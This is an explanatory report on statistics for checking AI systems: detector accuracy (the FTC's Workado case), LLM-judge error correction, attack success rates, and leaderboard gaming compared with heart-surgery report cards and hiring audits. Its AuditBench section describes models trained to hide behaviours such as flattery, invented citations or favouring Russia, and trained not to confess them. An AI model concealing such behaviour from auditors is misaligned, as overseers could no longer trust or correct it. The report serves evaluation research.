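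Evaluators can publish both an overall grade and the separate results, and several do. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* has a "nutrition label" that shows an overall letter grade above 14 separate ones. AILuminate's detailed reports also give the grade for each hazard. But people repeat the overall grade. The separate results matter most when a failure in one category would be unacceptable whatever the other scores. For those categories, a buyer is better off setting a limit before looking at the overall grade.

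A developer with room for only a few sentences can still report more than the grade. If 96 of a system's 12,000 answers violated the standard, the developer could write: "On AILuminate 1.0 in English, 0.8% of answers violated the standard, compared with 1.0% for the reference system. The worst category was privacy, at 2.1%. The test did not include expert attackers or long conversations."

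## Measuring the tools that check AI systems: detectors, graders and auditing agents

AILuminate's grades depend on language models, which classify each answer as violating the standard or not. Evaluators also use AI to detect machine-written text and search other models for hidden faults. These tools make mistakes too, so someone has to measure how many and what kind.

### Workado's 98%

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold an AI-text detector. Workado advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate at distinguishing text written by a person from text written by an AI program such as ChatGPT or Claude. It also said the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

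According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model behind its AI-text detector. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on such text. The students had tested their model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written items.

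When the FTC announced the case, it said that independent testing had found an "accuracy rate" of 53%, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the model's own developers. And 53% is the detector's sensitivity, which is different from its accuracy. Four quantities are easy to confuse here:

- sensitivity: the share of true cases that the detector flags
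- specificity: the share of all other items that it correctly leaves alone
- positive predictive value: the share of its flags that are right
- accuracy: the share of all items that it classifies correctly

*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students Sivesind and Winje's own page about their models, gives the results for research abstracts. People wrote half of those abstracts, so the specificity can be calculated from the results. The specificity for other text depends on the assumptions that the test of that text was also split evenly between human-written and machine-generated text, and that the FTC's two figures come from the same test.

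| Text | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 99.7% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| Non-academic text | 53.2% | 95.8% | 74.5% |

This detector would wrongly flag about one human text in 24, whereas a coin toss would flag half. If the assumptions hold, moving to everyday text hardly changed how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing, and the whole loss in performance came from AI text that it missed. That loss matters much more to a publisher trying to keep AI writing out than to a student worried about a false accusation.

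### When true cases are rare

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and checks 10,000 items of which 1% are true cases.

| | True cases | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is 32%. The detector makes few mistakes on any one kind of item, but there are 99 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a correct one. In general:

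positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of items that are true cases. At a base rate of 10%, the same detector's flags would be right 84% of the time, and at 50%, 98% of the time. Developers often test on samples in which half the items are true cases, which makes the flags look far more reliable than they will be in use.

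The detector in this example is 98% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and useless. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate, so very different detectors can have the same accuracy. It also treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad. Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses how high it must be to count as a flag. Lowering this cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so evaluators have to report which cut-off they used.

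Sensitivity is also hard to measure when true cases are rare. A sample of 10,000 items with a base rate of 1% contains only 100 true cases. If the detector flags 95 of them, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its sensitivity is 89% to 98%. Evaluators can collect extra true cases, but then they need a separate estimate of the base rate to calculate the predictive value.

### What medicine requires, and what the FTC required

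Medical researchers have the same problem with tests for disease. STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, first appeared in 2003, and its 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers must state what the test is for, how they chose the patients, and how they established who really had the disease. They must also say whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis, and what they did with unclear or missing results. They must print the table of test results against true diagnoses, with estimates of accuracy and their confidence intervals. STARD doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a study of a poor test can meet every item. But readers can use the full table and the description of the patients to judge whether the results apply to their own case.

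A STARD-style report on Workado's detector would have shown that the test items, the equivalent of patients in a diagnostic study, were research abstracts. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, has some similar requirements. Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, may not make any claim about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep its test data, with records of the mix of human and AI items, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use. It must also keep analyses such as the table of right and wrong classifications, email its subscribers about the settlement, and report on its compliance.

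Unlike a STARD report, these records stay with the company. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a draft that would have required Workado to post a statement of its evidence on its website, but the final order does not require this. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying that the duty to hold evidence was enough. The order restricts what Workado can claim but does not approve its product, and the company can still sell a weak detector if it describes it honestly.

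### Agreement between graders and people

Developers of automated graders usually report how often the grader agrees with human judges. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance, as Fleiss' kappa did for the three raters of the loss-of-control studies:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the detector in the 10,000-item example is a grader and the true labels are a human judge's. The two agree on 98.0% of items, but they would agree on 96.1% by chance, so kappa is only 0.48. If half the items were true cases, the same grader would agree with the judge on 96.5% of items and have a kappa of 0.93. Kappa therefore also depends on the base rate, and a high value on a balanced sample may not hold in real use.

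The right agreement statistic depends on the study design. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Cohen's kappa when the same two graders label every item, Fleiss' kappa for larger panels with simple categories, and Krippendorff's alpha when categories have an order or some ratings are missing. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate particular faults, so the share across the field could differ. Caban also proposes minimum values of alpha, such as 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed, but these are one researcher's suggestions.

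A single figure for a grader's agreement with people can't show whether it tends to miss faults or to report faults that aren't there. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, looked for missed faults directly. Their company runs an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and an automated check decides whether each test conversation passes. In 100 conversations, all of which the check passed, human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

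The language model used as the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned confirmations or the contents of the cart, and the model filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such faults. The pass-or-fail check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the grader's scores, which a test of the language model alone would not have revealed. The study covers one product at one company, so its rates are weak evidence about other graders, but its method of comparing the final verdict with a full human review would work for other products too.

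### Correcting a score for grader error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a grader's mistakes bias a system's score. For a grader that marks answers right or wrong, sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If θ is the system's true accuracy, then:

expected score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

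The first term comes from right answers that the grader accepts and the second from wrong answers that it also accepts. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the results are:

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This grader flatters weak systems, penalises strong ones and shrinks the difference between them. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

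θ = (score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A score of 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or 50%. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula works only if J isn't zero. A check that never flags anything, like the one at the coffee company, has a J of zero, so no formula can recover the true defect rate from its output.

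To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of answers, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers and accepts 60%, and people have labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers for calibration. The uncorrected score of 60% has a narrow margin of ±3 points, but it is wrong. The corrected score is 50%, with a margin of about ±10 points. If the evaluator had instead used 200 human labels on a random sample of answers, without the grader, the margin would have been ±7 points.

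Using a mediocre grader can be worse than using none, even after correcting for its errors. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before this method can beat using the human labels alone. They tried seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

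Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine them:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on the sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero when the grader is poor, leaving just the human labels. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain that a random human-checked sample allows valid estimates however biased the AI's labels are, because the sample reveals the errors. But the sample must resemble the material it is meant to represent. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works if the sample has a different share of right answers, provided the grader's error rates stay the same.

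That condition often fails when evaluators compare two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could check every method against the truth.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
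| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (J of 0.09) than Qwen (0.38). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison less accurate than making no correction. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction but overestimated the difference, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. In mathematics, where the judge was better, prediction-powered inference came close to the true difference, which was almost zero.

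The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same graders for every model and to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Fiedler's results suggest that this sample should include enough answers from each model to estimate the grader's errors on that model separately. When J is as low as 0.09, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than seeking a more sophisticated correction.

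### Auditing agents and planted faults

An auditing agent has a harder task than a grader because nobody tells it what to look for. It questions a model to find out whether the model has a hidden tendency. Measuring how often an agent succeeds requires knowing the right answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted the hidden tendencies themselves.

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The training used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, followed by a weaker or a stronger method of training the model not to confess. Each behaviour was trained in all four combinations, giving 56 models.

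The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model until the agent has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then lists ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour. Another language model checks whether any guess matches that behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
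|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Sampling tools that the agent operates itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Similar tools for which a helper model writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs its own test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Several tools that uncovered good evidence when tested alone didn't help the auditing agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for completing raw text, the agent never used it. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often and pursued the possible problems raised in the summaries. A tool's performance on its own therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will improve an audit.

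The success rate is a kind of sensitivity, averaged over behaviours, but the tools' effects varied widely between behaviours. Petri's summaries raised the agent's successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on models that defer to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare. The tools could have ranked differently on another set of 14 behaviours.

AuditBench doesn't measure specificity. Every model has a planted fault, and the agent must list ten guesses however little it finds, with no penalty for wrong ones. If only one guess matches in each successful run, about 94% of guesses miss the planted behaviour even with the best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that some of these may describe real quirks of the original Llama model, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would still have to check all ten guesses. Because the agent can't answer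 "nothing found", the benchmark also can't show how much to trust an audit that reports no problems. Allowing that answer and adding models with nothing planted would help with both problems. A baseline for how often ten guesses succeed without any access to the model would also help.

The larger question is whether planted faults can stand in for natural ones. The argument for using them is that sensitivity can't be calculated with natural faults, because nobody knows how many the audit missed. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, which may make planted faults easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

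The agent's success rate in AuditBench depended heavily on how the team planted the behaviours. Averaged over tools, it was 51.3% when the team used documents and the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% when it used example conversations and the stronger training. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Neither the success rates nor the ranking of tools held up across two ways of planting the same 14 behaviours, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for natural faults. AuditBench is more useful for finding kinds of model on which a tool fails than for estimating how likely an audit of a new model is to catch a problem.

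### Attack success rates

Counting ten guesses as one success is a choice that affects the number, and the same choice arises when testers try to make a system misbehave. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which they succeed. If each attempt at a request has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

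Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one method, based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and 31% for another, based on a single reply. More attempts raise the chance of at least one success. A method that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another.

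A reader can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. In all four cases below, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%.

| Chance per attempt | Success rate over 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 63% |
| 2% on half the requests, none on the rest | 43% |
| 10% on a tenth of the requests, none on the rest | 10% |
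| 100% on one request in 100, none on the rest | 1% |

To compare two systems, testers need to give both the same number of attempts and count success in the same way. The judge's errors can also distort the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail on 50% of requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of real failures (its sensitivity) and clears 84% of safe replies (its specificity). For the second, it catches 90% and clears 70%. The reported failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so the second system looks considerably less safe although both fail equally often. The judge's accuracy is the same for both systems, and so is its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), at 0.6. The difference in its errors shows up only if testers report sensitivity and specificity for each system.

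## What public rankings do to the numbers: heart surgeons and Chatbot Arena

Publishing a ranking gives the people in it a reason to raise their numbers, and they can often do so without getting better at the work. A grader's errors, by contrast, are the same whether or not anyone publishes the scores. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in 1990, and researchers have argued ever since about whether this helped or harmed patients. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that began in 2023, has led to a similar argument about AI developers.

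### Adjusting death rates for risk

New York first published figures for hospitals. The newspaper *Newsday* then requested the figures on individual surgeons under freedom-of-information law, and the state began publishing those too. One of the state's stated aims was to help patients choose.

Raw death rates are a poor guide for that purpose, because a surgeon who accepts very sick patients will lose more of them. The state therefore fits a statistical model to all its bypass patients. The model estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded risk factors, such as heart failure, and ignores who operated. Adding up these chances over one surgeon's patients gives the number of deaths to expect if the surgeon is average. Then:

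risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, reprint the state's figures for 17 surgeons in 1990–1992, when the state average was 2.99%. Here are four of them:

| Surgeon | Operations | Deaths | Expected deaths | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 613 | 5 | 14.5 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% to 2.4% |
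| B | 276 | 9 | 11.2 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.1% to 4.6% |
| C | 436 | 11 | 10.8 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.5% to 5.5% |
| D | 636 | 33 | 19.2 | 5.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% to 7.2% |

Surgeon B has a higher raw rate than C but a lower adjusted rate (9 ÷ 11.2 × 2.99% = 2.4%), because B's patients were sicker. The intervals for B and C overlap so much that the data can't show which is better. A is clearly better than the state average, and D is clearly worse.

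The formula corrects only for what hospitals record, and a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more than the database contains. The adjusted rate also depends on the state average at the time. By 2016 that average was 1.67%, according to Long Island Press' *Northwell Health Cardiac Surgery Programs Among New York's Best* (2019). A surgeon whose patients died exactly as often as expected would therefore have an adjusted rate of 2.99% in the early report and 1.67% in the later one.

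### Whether publication saved lives

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery in New York had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Their data covered 57,187 patients at all 30 hospitals in the state that did the operation. But a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without publication. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes a later study of patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, in which deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide. More than half of New York's improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with its report cards.

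Part of the fall may also have come from changes in how hospitals recorded illness. Green and Wintfeld found in 1995 that hospitals recorded congestive heart failure in 1.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and in 7.6% in 1991. Recording more illness raises the number of expected deaths. If a surgeon's expected deaths rise from 10 to 12 and 10 patients die, the adjusted rate falls from 2.99% to 2.49%, although neither the patients nor the surgery has changed. Even if doctors only started to record illness they used to leave out, applying one risk formula to both years will overestimate the improvement.

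Critics also suspected that surgeons were turning away the sickest patients. Omoigui and colleagues reported in 1996 that more high-risk patients were leaving New York for surgery. The Medicare study, however, found that the share of New York patients who had the operation out of state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Both findings could be right, since the sickest patients are a small part of the total.

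In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied heart attack patients because surgeons could not select them. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they arrive, so publishing bypass results should not change the mix of patients. The team followed older Medicare patients across the country from 1987 to 1994 and compared the change in New York and in Pennsylvania, which began publishing in 1992, with the change in other states. They measured illness by each patient's hospital spending in the year before treatment.

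After publication, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill by this measure, relative to patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such decline. The effects on what happened within a year were:

| Patients counted | Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Died | −1.0 to −1.2 |
| All heart attack patients | Died | +0.45 (weak evidence) |
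| All heart attack patients | Had bypass surgery | +0.6 to +0.9 |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Returned to hospital with heart failure | About +2 |

The additional operations all went to healthier patients. The first row roughly reproduces the favorable results of earlier studies, which counted only people who had the operation. The benefit disappears in the second row, which counts everyone who might have needed the operation. The two rows have different estimands, and only the first resembles what the state published.

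Dranove and colleagues assume that nothing else made the two states diverge from the rest. When they used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but a rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. They also found a benefit, in that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. They caution that their data cover only the first few years, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or leave.

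Surgeons' survey answers support the finding that they avoided risk. In a survey described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less willing to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for torn aorta surgery, but surgeons also had another reason to operate, because a torn aorta is usually fatal without surgery. In Britain, Bridgewater and colleagues found no evidence in 2007 that surgeons were accepting fewer high-risk patients, so publishing results may not always lead surgeons to avoid risk.

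The evidence of improvement is better over a longer period. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared regions between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey was the only region to start a programme in those years and the only one with a significant change in adjusted mortality, which fell. Such programmes can combine publication with private help for hospitals, and according to the review *Cardiac surgery report cards*, it is unclear whether publication itself lowered mortality. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons did not gain market share, but surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. If publication did save lives, it may have done so mainly by leading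 weak surgeons to stop practising, rather than by guiding patients to better ones.

### Ranks are less certain than rates

Surgeon B ranked eighth of the 17 surgeons, with nine deaths among 276 patients. Three more deaths would have put B eleventh, and three fewer would have put B third. Chance alone typically changes a count of nine deaths by about three.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter calculated this uncertainty for every surgeon. They used a computer to generate thousands of plausible sets of true death rates, ranked the surgeons in each set, and took the middle 95% of each surgeon's ranks as an interval. They could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the upper or lower half. Most of the rates are close together, so a small change in one moves it past several others.

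They repeated the exercise with a multilevel model, which treats surgeons as members of one population and pulls extreme rates towards the average, especially when a surgeon has done few operations. This makes the individual rates more accurate but also bunches them more tightly, so the ranks become even less certain. They could now confidently place only two surgeons in the bottom half of the list and none in the top half.

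Green and Wintfeld found that 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year, and took this as a sign that the risk adjustment was inaccurate. Ranking the surgeons at random would have moved about 50%. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reply that so much movement is unavoidable when people of similar ability are ranked, however good the adjustment. They also warn that low-ranked institutions will tend to rise the next year without improving, because their low rank was partly bad luck.

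The top and bottom of a ranking can still be informative. The 2006 study found that patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would use rankings to pick out extreme cases for investigation, but not to judge those cases.

New York's reports mark surgeons whose adjusted rates differ significantly from the state average, which is safer than ranking every surgeon. But if 87 surgeons were all equally good, about two would get a favourable mark by chance and about two an unfavourable one. Hospitals also turn the marks back into rankings. Northwell Health announced in *Northwell cardiac surgery, cardiology programs rank among New York's best* that one of its surgeons was the only one in the state with a significantly low rate for bypass surgery alone in 2017–2019.

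### How votes become a rating

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)]

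The ratings are the values that best fit all the votes. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 17 points above wins about 52%. If a model wins about half its votes, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347 ÷ √(number of votes), or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena's policies broke this assumption. It examined two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions made one model public, and it ranked second. The software developer Simon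 Willison notes that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

### The best of 27

If all 27 versions were equally good, their ratings would still differ by chance, and the highest would on average be about two standard errors above their true rating.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the highest, in standard errors | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
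|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The published confidence interval also becomes misleading. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time, so the interval for the highest of 27 ratings includes the true value only about 50% of the time (0.975²⁷).

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena's *Our response* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can still gain from ordinary noise by publishing the higher score.

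The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena replies that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table.

Much of the gap exists because the simulated versions differ in true quality, whereas Arena's figure includes only luck. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 11 points. The highest score will be about 46 points above the average version. About 35 of those points will be a real difference in quality, and the other 11 will be luck, which more votes would remove.

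Arena considers the real part a benefit, because the site has helped a developer find its best model. But "best" here means preferred by Arena's users, whose preferences may differ from other people's. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

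Developers can also train models on prompts from Arena's users. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

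Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer could test, for example to three at a time. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), does neither. Any developer may test several versions if Arena has capacity, and Arena reports the results of unreleased models privately to the developer. But if a developer releases a model after anonymous testing, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer who wants a ranking for a model just before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also now lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models withdrawn from voting, while Arena's official list had 47.

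Fresh votes correct well for luck if Arena discards the earlier ones. If it pools 1,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, a third of the bias remains, or about 7 of the 22 points. Fresh votes from the same users don't correct for a developer tuning a model to those users' tastes.

### Luck, gaming and real improvement

Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her version is stronger, since a regularity can weaken without becoming useless. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the related claim, also in the 1970s, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the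 more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it tends to distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

So Campbell's law covers harm to the activity as well as to the number. Recording more heart failure in the same patients corrupts the indicator, and refusing to operate on the sickest patients distorts their care. Publishing the luckiest of 27 scores fits neither law well, because it would inflate the rating even if no developer changed a model in response to the leaderboard. Both laws are compatible with real improvement.

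Measuring again can partly separate the causes. A lucky score falls back when the same test is repeated on new data. A score raised by gaming usually stays high on a repeat of the same test but drops on a different test that measures the same quality. Real improvement should show up on both.

| Why the number improves | Heart surgery | Chatbot Arena | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, then selection | A hospital advertises its best year | A developer publishes the best of many versions | Publishing every result; scoring the chosen one again on new data; giving intervals instead of ranks |
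| Gaming the measure | Doctors record more risk factors | A developer tunes a model to Arena's voters | Auditing the records; checking against a different measure |
| Changing what gets counted | Surgeons decline the sickest patients | A developer ranks one model and releases another | Counting everyone with the illness; testing the released model |
| Real improvement | Hospitals improve care, or weak surgeons leave | A developer builds a better model | Giving participants detailed results they can learn from |

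These remedies can conflict. Detailed results help a hospital find its mistakes, but Arena's private reports also let developers pick the luckiest version of a model. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter saw the same danger in a British scheme that sent schools their exam results confidentially, because a school could quote only the flattering ones. Counting everyone with the illness, as Dranove and colleagues suggest, removes much of the reason to turn patients away. It also gives a better measure of a hospital's heart care, but a worse measure of the surgeon, because the result then depends on many other doctors.

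## Scores that came to be used as pass marks: hiring audits in New York and software vulnerabilities

Surgeons and AI developers in a public ranking gain from every extra point. When a score has a pass mark, only the points near it matter, and the pass mark is often set by people who didn't design the score. New York City requires employers to publish a ratio for their hiring software. The city sets no minimum, but many readers judge the ratio against 0.8, a figure from a federal rule of thumb. The payment card industry fails computer systems that have a flaw with a severity score of 4.0 or higher, although the score's maintainers warn that it does not measure risk.

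### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or sort job applicants or employees up for promotion. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, limits the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't cover a recruiter who gives equal weight to the tool's score and her own reading of a CV.

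An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two numbers for each group:

- selection rate = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women move forward, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

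Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

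The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, and each group's numbers, rates and ratios. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it started using the tool.

Local Law 144 does not set a failing ratio. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require employers to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply fully with Local Law 144. Using a tool without an audit breaks the law, even if the tool treats every group alike.

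### The federal rule of thumb

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, has called this "merely a rule of thumb".

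Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job. So a ratio of 0.7 was a reason to investigate further, and a ratio of 0.9 did not rule out adverse impact.

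Even this modest status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The dispute is about disparate-impact liability, which applies to practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). NT Lakis expects the change to have little practical effect on private employers.

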